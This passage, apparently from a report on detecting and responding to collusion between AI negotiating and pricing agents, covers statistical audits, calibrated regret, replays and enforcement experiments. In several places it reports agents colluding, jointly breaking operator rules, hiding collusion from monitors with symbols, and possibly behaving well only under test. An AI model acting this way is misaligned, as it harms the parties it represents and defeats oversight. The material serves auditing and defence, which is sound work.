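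A transcript can show a plan to collude that the agents never carried out, which *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". Two Kimi-K2 agents told to collude did not clearly benefit, even when the researchers let them choose their tasks first. They didn't take the better tasks that were available.

Outcomes can also favour a coalition when the joint score looks normal. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared supplies usually gained an advantage over the outsiders when instructed to raise their own reward. The team's overall regret stayed about as low as in ordinary runs, so an auditor who checked only the joint score would have found nothing wrong, just as the avoidable-loss test does not flag P4.

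Public messages often don't help either. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, some members had secret instructions to push the group towards an option that the evidence didn't support. In 57% of these attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. A simple rule based on votes for the colluders' option separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly, but it could only be applied after the vote. That delay matters less when auditing a signed contract. The bigger obstacle is that the auditor has to know which option the colluders wanted, and auditors rarely know which contract a bribe was meant to buy.

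The auditor therefore has to compare both kinds of evidence. For the motor contract, the main combinations are these.

| | Messages contain no sign of a side deal | Messages contain an offer of a favour, and the other negotiator accepts |
|---|---|---|
| P6 signed | No evidence of collusion | An agreement to collude that may not have been carried out |
| P7 signed | Probably an error, unless the negotiator's test record makes this unlikely | Strong evidence if the favour depended on signing P7 |
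| P4 signed | Could be hard bargaining or a hidden side deal | Strong evidence if the favour depended on signing P4 |

The words "depended on" matter because negotiators exchange offers all the time. A promise written into the contract isn't a side deal. The auditor should look for a promise that benefits someone other than the buyer and was made before the buyer's negotiator gave something up. The order matters because a favour first mentioned after both sides had signed can't have caused them to sign, unless the negotiators had an earlier understanding.

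Private messages are more useful than public ones if the auditor can get them. In the GPT-5.4-mini experiment, a monitoring model read the private channel and told the whole team about any coalition planning, which cut the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The agents had instructions to collude, so the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise among honest agents.

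### From cooperative teams to rival parties

*Colosseum*'s measurements depend on conditions that an auditor of a real contract may not have. The researchers know who is in the coalition because they created it. Each agent acts once, so none can return a favour in a later round. Most of the teams use copies of a single model. The private channel adds communication as well as secrecy, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changed the agents' behaviour. Giving the same pair an extra public channel would help separate the two effects.

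The tasks are also cooperative: every agent is supposed to raise one joint score. A buyer and a supplier have no such score, and each negotiator is supposed to favour its own party. That *Colosseum*'s method would work for them is therefore an inference that the experiments don't test.

Part of the method seems likely to transfer. If the firms have agreed on a selection rule, its score can serve as the nominal objective. Under the Nash rule, P4 falls 250 short of P6's product of 1,120, and P7 falls 620 short. The shortfall shows that the result differs from what the firms agreed to aim for, but not why.

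Coalition advantage is harder to apply here. If both motor negotiators are colluding, no negotiator is left outside the coalition to compare them with. The measure works better when three suppliers compete for the buyer's order and two are suspected of colluding, because the auditor can compare those two with the third. Even then, the buyer may lose the most, so the auditor would have to check the buyer's score separately.

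## Checking a series of agreements for patterns

A bribe for P4 may leave no trace in a single contract, but a negotiator that betrays its party once may do so again, and the party's losses become measurable over many contracts.

Suppose the motor buyer uses the same negotiator for a year. It signs 25 contracts with one supplier, with an average gain of 15 points, and 100 contracts with other suppliers, with an average gain of 27. The standard deviation is 10, so about two-thirds of gains fall within 10 points of the average. A single contract with a gain of 15 is only 1.2 standard deviations below 27, and about one in nine ordinary contracts would have a gain that low or lower.

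Averages vary less than single contracts because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The *standard error*, the typical size of a chance difference between the two averages, is

$$10\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{25} + \tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 2.24.$$

The actual difference of 12 is about 5.4 standard errors. If the negotiator bargained equally well with every supplier, a shortfall this large would occur by chance about once in 25 million tries.

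### False alarms and small thefts

If an auditor checks 200 honest pairs of negotiators against a threshold that 5% of honest pairs fail, about ten will fail. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. A pair then fails only if its shortfall is at least 3.5 standard errors, and the chance of one or more false alarms among the 200 is at most 5%. The motor buyer's negotiator still fails under this stricter threshold.

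With the stricter threshold, the auditor misses smaller thefts. If the negotiator gave away 3 points per contract instead of 12, the shortfall would usually stay under 3.5 standard errors however many contracts the negotiator signed with that supplier, because the 100 comparison contracts alone contribute a standard error of 1 point. The auditor would need about 270 contracts with the supplier and 270 comparison contracts before a 3-point shortfall typically reached the threshold.

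These calculations also assume that the contracts are independent. But a single event, such as a factory fire that raises a supplier's prices for three months, often affects several contracts with that supplier. If the gains from the 25 contracts have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, they provide only about as much information as four independent contracts. The difference of 12 is then 2.4 standard errors, and the pair passes.

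### Harder contracts and stronger opponents

The supplier may have received the harder orders. Suppose the buyer's negotiator averages a gain of 31 on standard orders and 11 on rush orders, whichever supplier it faces.

| | Standard orders | Rush orders | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspected supplier | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Other suppliers | 80 | 20 | 27 |

The mix of orders explains the entire difference. The auditor should therefore compare rush orders with rush orders, unless the negotiator chose which supplier got them. In that case, sending the orders to this supplier could have been the favour.

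The supplier may also have a better negotiator, since models differ in ability. The auditor can check this if other buyers share their results. Suppose their negotiators average a gain of 20 in 100 contracts with this supplier and 28 in 400 contracts with other suppliers. They also do 8 points worse against this supplier, so only 4 of the 12 points are specific to the motor buyer's negotiator. The standard error of those 4 points is 2.5, because it combines the uncertainty of four averages. The difference is therefore only 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is too weak to support an accusation.

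Even when an agent really does treat its opponents differently, it may not be colluding. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a 2005 league in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with an opponent or defect for a selfish gain. Some of the lowest-scoring programs kept cooperating with the winner, APavlov, while it defected against them. They didn't do this with standard strategies, so they appeared to be colluding with APavlov. But they were equally generous to the investigators' own entry. The paper concludes that nobody can denounce a program for collusion if the behaviour that triggered the cooperation is a reasonable way of playing to win.

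### Screens that honest bidders pass

An auditor can also ask whether any honest motive could explain the record. Economists use such tests, called *screens*, to look for cartels. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) presents a screen that uses every firm's bids to calculate how often a firm would have won if it had raised or lowered all its bids by the same percentage.

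For example, suppose a firm bids $100,000 for each of 100 contracts and wins 20. The lowest bid wins, and the other bids show that the firm would have won 40 contracts if it had bid 1% less. If its cost is $c$ thousand dollars per contract, its actual bids were at least as profitable only if

$$20(100 - c) \ge 40(99 - c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c \ge 98.$$

An honest firm could have a cost of $98,000 or more. But if the auditor knows that the work costs about $90,000, the firm gave up an easy profit, as a cartel member would to protect the others. A firm that already bids in its own best interest gives up no such profit, so it passes the check.

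### Calibrated regret

The screen requires every firm's bids. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that uses only one seller's log. It measures *calibrated regret*. For each price that the seller's program posted, the auditor takes the rounds in which the program posted it and calculates how much more the best alternative price would have earned in those same rounds. The auditor then adds up the results and divides by the number of rounds:

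$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p}\,\max_{q}\sum_{t:\,p_t = p}\Big[(q-c)\,x_t(q) - (p-c)\,x_t(p)\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $p_t$ is the price posted in round $t$, $c$ is the cost per item, and $x_t(q)$ is the number of items that would sell in round $t$ at price $q$.

Suppose the motor supplier also sells spare bearings online. Each bearing costs the supplier $4, and its program posts a price of $10 on 60 days and $8 on the other 40. The table shows the daily sales and profit that each price would have brought.

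| Days | Price posted | At $8 | At $9 | At $10 | Regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $10 | 9 sold, $36 | 8 sold, $40 | 6 sold, $36 | $4 |
| 40 | $8 | 9 sold, $36 | 4 sold, $20 | 2 sold, $12 | $0 |

On the 60 days when the program posted $10, it would have earned $4 more a day by posting $9. On the 40 days when it posted $8, no other price would have earned more. The calibrated regret is (60 × 4 + 40 × 0)/100, or $2.40 a day.

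Hartline and colleagues treat low calibrated regret as evidence against collusion because a cartel member has to keep its price up when a lower one would earn it more. A seller with low regret isn't making that sacrifice. A seller can also pass the audit whatever its rivals do. If every seller passes, their prices approach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no seller can gain by replacing any of its prices with another. Their prices may still move together. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more during the week, when demand is higher, and Hartline and colleagues don't regard this as collusion.

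High regret is weaker evidence, because a badly designed program would have it too. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing programs are available and a regulator can fairly require sellers to use them. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise presents the audit as a way to enforce the use of programs that reach competitive prices. That argument works for a regulator setting a standard, but an auditor who accuses a negotiator of taking bribes still has to rule out incompetence.

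### Why one best price is too weak a test

A simpler measure, *best-in-hindsight regret*, compares what the seller earned with the most it could have earned by posting the same price in every round. The bearing program earned $36 a day. Posting $8 every day would also have earned $36, while $9 would have averaged $32 and $10 would have averaged $26.40. The program's regret is therefore zero, although it overcharged on 60 days out of 100.

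A colluding seller can use this gap. In Hartline and colleagues' example, two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 compete for buyers who value each product between 0 and 1. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges these buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as the second seller.

The assumptions about buyers determine the first seller's profits. It earns an average of 0.178 per round, slightly more than the 0.177 from the best single price, 0.52, so an auditor using the simpler measure would pass it. But the seller would have averaged 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. The calibrated measure detects this because it evaluates the 0.66 rounds separately.

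The simpler measure can fail even when neither seller has special information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market in which one seller uses a common kind of learning program that mostly posts whichever price has earned the most so far. The other seller can steer that program into posting high prices for a large share of the rounds. Both sellers then earn more than they could in any correlated equilibrium, yet each seller's best-in-hindsight regret shrinks towards zero.

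### How much data the audit needs

A real log doesn't show what would have sold at prices the program didn't post. The 2024 audit therefore requires the program to pick each price at random, give every price some chance, and log the chances. Suppose $9 had a 10% chance one day, came up, and sold 8 bearings. The auditor counts this as 80 sales at $9, and counts zero for $9 on days when another price came up. Over many days, these counts average out to the daily sales the program would have made by always posting $9.

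Some sellers never want to post certain prices, so the 2025 version drops the requirement that every price have some chance of being posted. For a price that had no chance, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the log, which are the sales at the next lower price that did have a chance. If the bearing program sometimes posted $8 but never $9 on the 60 days, the auditor would assume that 9 bearings would have sold at $9. The missing data would raise the estimated regret on those days from $4 to $9.

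The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

$$T \ge 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{r}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^{2},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ is the highest, $r$ is the regret that a seller may have and still pass, $\alpha$ is the allowed chance of error, and $\pi$ is the smallest chance that the program gives to any price it uses. With five prices up to 1, a permitted regret of 0.05, a 5% chance of error and a $\pi$ of 1%, the formula gives about 1.4 billion rounds. Raising $\pi$ to 5% cuts this to 61 million, but a program that meets the requirement by mixing in random prices would then choose a quarter of its prices without regard to profit.

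These are worst-case guarantees, and a much shorter log may often be enough. Hartline and colleagues say the audit suits online markets with very frequent sales, whereas the motor buyer's negotiator signed only 125 contracts in a year.

### Passing with a higher cost

If the auditor believed that each bearing cost $6 instead of $4, the same log would not suggest collusion. On the 60 days, prices of $9 and $10 would each have earned $24, and $8 only $18. On the other 40 days, $8 would still have been the best price. The calibrated regret would therefore fall from $2.40 to zero.

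Auditors rarely know a seller's exact cost, so the audit passes a seller if any cost in a plausible range gives low regret. In the 2025 paper's simulation, two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 competed for a million rounds. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the highest equilibrium prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would pass if the auditor allowed for costs up to 0.3, even though it would fail at its true cost.

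This program had been given its true cost, but it learned prices that would have been competitive for a seller with higher costs. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market, and note that a regulator could require firms that supply pricing programs to log the cost each program was given.

### High prices without threats

The audit works only if every seller has to pass it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers in a market where the cheaper one makes the sale. The monopoly price is 1, but costs are zero, so competition should push the price almost to zero. The first seller uses any *no-regret* program, meaning one whose average regret, measured against the best fixed price in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. The second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution, whatever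 the first one charges.

Suppose the second seller picks any price from 0 to 1 with equal probability. If the first seller posts $p$, it makes the sale with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average. That average is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the program learns to post about 0.5 and earns 0.25. The second seller makes the sale in the half of rounds when its price is lower, and earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

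The second seller can do better by choosing a price above $p$ with probability $h/p$, for every $p$ between some number $h$ and 1. The first seller then earns $p \times h/p = h$ at any price in that range. A small adjustment to the distribution makes prices just below 1 the most profitable, so the program learns to post those. The second seller usually undercuts them and earns

$$h\ln(1/h),$$

which is largest when $h = 1/e$. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best distribution for markets with up to 200 price levels and found average prices above two-thirds of the monopoly price. They also proved that any strategy at least as profitable as uniform random pricing keeps prices at a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, though the fraction they could prove is small.

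Neither seller threatens the other, and the second can't punish a price cut because it doesn't react to prices. This conflicts with a common view in economics, shared by Calvano and colleagues, that collusion requires rewards and punishments. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still includes punishment in its definition of collusion, along with harm to a third party. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to change. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes another route to high prices without threats, in which programs are slow to discover the value of competing and drift into high prices together because their choices are statistically linked.

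In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch the second seller. If the first seller posts a price just below 1, the second could win every round by posting slightly less and would earn nearly 1 instead of 0.37, so the second seller's calibrated regret is large. The researchers add that two sellers can't both have vanishing calibrated regret while keeping prices above the competitive level.

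The second seller can reasonably answer that if it had undercut every time, the first seller's program would have learned to cut its own price. Calibrated regret doesn't account for this because it holds the rival's prices fixed. So the audit can show that the second seller kept prices up, but not that the two sellers coordinated. If the rule forbids coordination, the second seller may not have broken it. A rule against high calibrated regret would cover the second seller's conduct and protect buyers, whether or not that conduct counts as coordination.

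### Would a firm choose a colluding program?

Programs that learn to collude in a laboratory matter less if no sensible firm would use them. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) trained 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers. They sorted the 1,000 programs by how well each had colluded with its training partner and how well it held up against an opponent designed to exploit it. Each firm then chose a type of program and how fast that program would keep learning, and the program played against one it had not trained with. The games lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

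Luo and colleagues looked for equilibria, pairs of choices that neither firm wants to change. They measured profit on a scale from 0% for full competition to 100% for monopoly. When both firms had the same costs, profit was about 70% in one equilibrium and about 50% in another, in which firms mixed several types of program. Firms can therefore end up colluding when each just picks the program that serves it best. They found no credible threats among the trained pairs.

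When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, collusion no longer persisted. The lower-cost firm did better with a competitive program. Calvano and colleagues had found strong collusion between firms with even more unequal costs, but both firms had to use the same learning settings.

Pairs that had trained together exceeded 80% with little or no further learning. Luo and colleagues suggest this may help reveal earlier coordination. If two supposedly unrelated programs settle on high prices from their first day, an auditor should ask whether they trained together. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing each agent's prices separately can miss coordination that is visible only in their joint behaviour, so an auditor needs to compare the two logs.

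### From prices to offers

A pricing program posts thousands of prices to many customers, so an auditor can estimate how much would have sold at a different price. But a negotiator makes each offer to one opponent, whose answer depends on everything earlier in the negotiation. The motor log records that the supplier's negotiator answered P5 with P6, but not how it would have answered if the buyer's negotiator had asked for 66 points instead of 61.

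The auditor does know what would have happened if a negotiator had accepted an open offer. Suppose that in each of 20 negotiations with the suspected supplier, the buyer's negotiator refused an offer worth 28 points to the buyer, then signed contracts worth 15 on average. In 50 negotiations with other suppliers, it refused similar offers and then signed contracts worth 31 on average. Refusing gained it an average of 3 points with the other suppliers but lost it an average of 13 with this one. The 13 points are its calibrated regret for one action, refusing an offer of 28, with one opponent.

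The auditor has to count every such refusal, including those that led to a better deal, because any negotiator looks guilty if the auditor counts only those that led to a worse one. This check can't detect a side deal in which the supplier's negotiator never makes the good offer.

Auditing for a party has one advantage over auditing a seller for a regulator. A seller benefits if the regulator overestimates its costs, but the motor buyer wants its own auditor to know its true scores. If the auditor has those scores on file, it doesn't have to accept whichever disagreement point makes the negotiator look best.

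A harder problem is that opponents adapt. If the buyer's negotiator accepted every offer worth 28, suppliers would soon stop offering more. *Policy regret* accounts for this by comparing what an agent earned with what it would have earned if it had followed a different rule and the others had reacted to the change. Hartline and colleagues reject this measure for pricing because it can excuse a cartel member whose undercutting would have started a price war. In bargaining that excuse is often legitimate, since a buyer's negotiator is supposed to consider how suppliers will respond. To estimate policy regret, however, the auditor must know how they would have responded.

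### Who benefits from each negotiator's choices

Colluding agents may give something up to help each other. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (2022) cites a 2013 paper by Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, which measures how each player's actions change the other players' payoffs.

An auditor might apply this idea when three suppliers compete for the motor buyer's orders. The invented figures in the table show how each negotiator's offers changed everyone's average result per order, in thousands of dollars, compared with the offers it usually makes in tests.

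| Offers made by | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | Effect on the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's negotiator | −1 | +5 | −2 | −2 |
| B's negotiator | +4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| C's negotiator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's negotiator gave up $1,000 per order and B gained $5,000. B's negotiator also gave up $1,000, and A gained $4,000. The two concessions together left A $3,000 and B $4,000 better off, while C lost $3,000 and the buyer lost $4,000. The auditor doesn't need to suspect A and B in advance, because the table covers every pair.

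A shortage could produce the same pattern. If A ran out of steel and gave up the orders for which B was the closest rival, its offers would help B without any agreement between them. The table also depends on a comparison with "usual" offers, whose effects the auditor can estimate only by finding out how the other negotiators would have responded to them.

### Replays, swaps and simulated opponents

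An auditor can sometimes find out by running the negotiators again, since they are software. To replay the motor talks, the auditor restores both negotiators to their state just after P5, changes the next offer, and lets them continue. A language model may answer differently each time, so this takes many runs. If the supplier's negotiator accepts one offer in 30 of 50 runs and a slightly different offer in 15 of another 50, the acceptance rates differ by about three standard errors.

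A replay comes closest to showing what would have happened, but it requires the exact models, instructions and memory from both sides. The supplier has little reason to hand over its negotiating agent, since the buyer's auditor could test it indefinitely to find its limits. An independent auditor could run the replays and report only the results.

The auditor can instead swap opponents. She has the buyer's negotiator bargain over the same contracts with another supplier's negotiator, and has another buyer's negotiator bargain over them with the suspected supplier's negotiator. Using the same contracts means the mix of orders can't explain a difference in results, and the second buyer's results show how strong the suspected supplier's negotiator is. If the first buyer's negotiator does unusually badly only against that supplier's negotiator, even after allowing for its strength, something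 about the pair is responsible.

If a pair of agents behaves differently after one is swapped out, the cause may be a harmless habit the original pair formed by training together. In the study by Luo and colleagues, separately trained sellers that didn't adapt to each other could earn even less than competitive sellers. The auditor should therefore let new pairs practise before comparing them with the old one. Swapping agents is easier than replaying a negotiation because the auditor can start new negotiations instead of restoring a saved state.

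If the supplier won't cooperate, the auditor can train a simulated opponent on the supplier's past offers. This takes few resources and allows any number of runs, but the simulation is least reliable for offers unlike those in the log. If the buyer's negotiator always bargained softly with this supplier, the log doesn't show how the supplier responds to firm offers. Offers from the supplier's talks with other buyers would help fill that gap.

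All three methods can miss a negotiator that behaves well during tests. Hartline and colleagues raise this objection to testing pricing programs on simulated inputs, citing Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to emit less during emissions tests. The auditor should make a test look as much like an ordinary negotiation as possible. If the suspected favour was a concession to another client the following week, the test has to include that second negotiation, because without it the buyer's negotiator has nothing to gain by signing P4.

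## Responding when an audit finds collusion

Suppose the auditor learns that the motor buyer's negotiator accepted P4 while P6 was still open, just after the supplier's negotiator had offered it a favour for another client. Honest negotiators sometimes produce suspicious records, so the buyer has to decide which responses are justified before it has proof of collusion.

Every response costs something even if the negotiators are innocent. If a response costs $C$ and would recover $L$ from real collusion, it is worthwhile when the probability of collusion is above

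$$\frac{C}{L}.$$

P6 is worth $13,000 more to the buyer than P4. If holding the contract for a week costs $1,000 and could save that $13,000, the buyer should hold it when the probability of saving the money is above about 8%. If new talks cost $5,000, the threshold is 38%.

### What each response requires

The buyer can freely pause a contract only before it becomes binding. After that, refusing delivery or payment could put the buyer in breach. The two firms should therefore agree in advance that any deal their negotiators accept becomes binding only after a few days, so that a single flag is enough to pause it. During the pause, the auditor should copy the logs, instructions and memory of the buyer's negotiator, because later steps may erase them.

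The auditor can then ask for reasons. The most useful questions have checkable answers, such as when P6 arrived and whether the other client later got unusually good terms. If the negotiator is a language model, its account of its own motives is weaker evidence, because it may make up a plausible story afterwards.

The firms can sometimes reopen the talks without a finding of collusion. If they had signed P7, both would gain by switching to P6, and the buyer could propose this without accusing anyone. But the supplier loses 18 points in a move from P4 to P6, so it will probably refuse unless the evidence is strong or the contract lets the buyer withdraw.

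Claiming compensation requires the most evidence. The buyer has to show both that collusion caused a loss and what an honest negotiator would have won. A shortfall of 12 points on each of the year's 25 contracts with the suspected supplier comes to $300,000. If 8 of those points reflect the supplier's stronger negotiator, as in the earlier comparison with other buyers, the claim drops to $100,000, and the remaining 4-point shortfall could be due to chance.

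Changing the system requires evidence about the cause, since a change that leaves the cause in place may achieve nothing.

### A rule that nobody could follow

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried several such changes on pairs of language models that were already colluding. The models played a game from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), in which two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a piece of Python code for bugs. They exchange two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters, and then each accepts or rejects the other's work.

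Under the rule, an agent may accept only on the basis of the other agent's complete log, which records every tool call that agent made. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit into the messages, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject.

The reward, however, favors accepting correct work. Each agent earns 10 points for judging the other's work correctly, and 10 more if the other judges its work correctly. If both did their work correctly, they earn 20 points each when both accept and nothing when both reject. Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues saw pairs accept each other's work in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs agreed to do so in their messages, while in others one agent privately relaxed the rule.

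"Collusion" is a strong word for this. The agents break their instructions together, but they do it for a reward the operator set, and accepting usually gives the right verdict. Cahyono grants that relaxing an impossible rule is a reasonable adaptation, and is more concerned that the agents keep doing it when they no longer have a reason to.

To study this, Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved the history. Cahyono collected 15 histories each for GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, then resumed from the 45 saved histories under different conditions. The whole study took 1,325 runs. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the episodes that followed.

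| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward continues, 10-point penalty and audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
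| Reward stops, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received the reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion. But telling two of the models that the reward had stopped barely changed how much they colluded. GPT-6-Luna colluded less on average after being told, but its collusion fell in only 8 of its 15 histories, which could be chance.

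The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the complete log. But if both agents' work was right, accepting still earned each of them 10 points, while rejecting earned nothing. A larger penalty might therefore have worked. Adding a message that named the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna and a modest one on the other two models.

### Replacing an agent, wiping its memory or fixing the cause

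Cahyono replaced one agent by wiping its memory but keeping its name. With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted, so the pair no longer colluded. The old agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner made no difference.

With the reward still in place, the newcomer also learned to accept. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run under both conditions. When the newcomer ran on a different model from the old agent, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

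The language models had apparently learned to treat a summary as good enough evidence regardless of their partner, unlike the Q-learning pricing programs described earlier, whose habits worked only with their usual partners.

Wiping both memories ended collusion in every history. Deleting only part of the memory was unreliable. Removing the old chat stopped GPT-6-Luna from colluding, but DeepSeek continued. In a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last two episodes stopped colluding at once, while those that could remember five stopped gradually as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

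Cahyono also removed the original cause by telling the agents that complete logs could now get through. Bob's work in these episodes contained planted faults. Alice accepted it in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. These results are encouraging, but they only show whether an agent rejects bad work when it has the full log. An agent might still accept a summary when reading the log takes more effort.

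In another pilot, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. The partner lost 10 points if an agent honestly answered "no". All 60 answers from colluding agents were honest, so direct factual questions may be worth asking, though other models might answer differently.

### From checking code to bargaining

Alice and Bob check each other's work. They don't bargain or represent parties, so these percentages can't predict how often negotiators would continue a side deal. Results varied even within the game. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, collusion fell to 1 episode in 25 after they were told that the reward had stopped, although this test used only five histories. Cahyono also tried two simulated markets, but fresh agents there didn't compete, so there was no honest behaviour to compare with.

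The importance of memory seems the finding most likely to carry over to negotiators built on language models, because many of them also keep notes or transcripts. After the auditor has copied everything, the motor buyer can restart its negotiator without these records. The buyer can't wipe the memory of the supplier's negotiator, which may keep offering favours. The restarted negotiator should refuse them as long as nothing rewards it for accepting. But if the vendor still trains it to maximise the average result across clients, it may learn to accept them again.

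Firms also write rules that their negotiators can't follow. Suppose the buyer requires a manager's approval for any contract worth less than 50 points, but the manager takes two days to reply and the talks last ten minutes. A negotiator rewarded for closing deals will do better by skipping the approval, and so will any negotiator that replaces it. Approval fast enough to arrive before the talks end would remove the problem.

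### Written rules and enforced rules

The easiest change is to add "do not collude" to the negotiator's instructions. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared such an instruction with rules that a program enforced. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms run by language models could each make two products. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each making mostly one product and facing little competition in it.

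Three of the six pairings used a single model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three mixed two of these. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three conditions (no rule, a written ban in the prompt, and enforcement), for 90 runs per condition. In the enforced condition, a program checked the public production figures every round. It could warn a firm, fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, or suspend it from the market. Firms could also earn back good standing.

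The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the levels expected from independent competitors.

| | No rule | Written rule | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

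Enforcement lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The written rule helped with Grok-4 Fast, whose grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The threat of enforcement wasn't enough by itself, as the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards enforcement. The program punished specialisation and concentration, which the grades also measure, so firms could improve their grade by avoiding whatever triggered a fine. Total profits were 16% lower than with no rule, which suggests more competition, but fines may account for part of the fall. The enforced condition also gave firms a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, so better information may explain part of the effect.

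Under an equivalent rule for the motor buyer, the platform would block any contract worth less to the buyer than an open offer, unless a manager approved it. This would stop P4 while P6 was open. Negotiators could get around the rule by never putting P6 on the record, much as firms in the experiment might learn to stay just below the thresholds.

The wording of instructions can matter in less obvious ways. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, ran a similar market with Google's Gemini. When the prompt was about efficiency, the two firms had completely divided the products after two rounds. When the prompt told them to dominate the competition, they had only partly specialised after five rounds. The test was small and informal, but it is a good reason to try several versions of a prompt before using one.

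### Comparing preventive measures

Idowu and colleagues sort the methods people use against collusion into sanctions, leniency for those who report it, monitoring, market design and governance. They suggest a version of each for AI.

Sanctions should apply to the vendor of a negotiating agent or the firm that uses it, because sanctions only work on those who can respond to them. A firm that expects a fine like the €2.93 billion the European Commission imposed on a group of truck makers in 2016 can change its conduct. An agent with a frozen policy can't respond to a fine until someone retrains it. If a platform bans the agent, the vendor can change 1% of its parameters and release it under a new name.

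Penalties during training can reduce collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning programs lost points for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. But the penalty would also apply to an honest seller who charges more because its costs are unusually high.

Under leniency programmes, the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way. Banerjee (2023) proposed a version for pricing programs in which the first to cut its price gets a guaranteed income, but only if rivals then cut theirs to punish it. If the programs respond to the guarantee, they race to cut prices and nobody has to pay it. Leniency is harder to apply to software that has drifted into collusion, because the software may have no representation of colluding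 that it could report. Agents could also file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. For the motor firms, offering leniency to vendors makes more sense, because vendors' staff can read the logs.

Monitoring provides the evidence for the other measures. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits as well as audits triggered by a flag, because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect a check. Monitoring also gives agents a reason to hide collusion, as the sellers in the double auctions did when they switched to symbols.

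Market design makes collusion harder to sustain. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others before they can retaliate. New competitors can also make collusion harder to sustain. Three French mobile operators avoided offering low-cost brands until Free Mobile entered the market in 2012, and then all three launched one. The motor buyer could collect sealed offers from several suppliers before its negotiator starts to bargain. An offer close to P6 would make P4 hard to defend.

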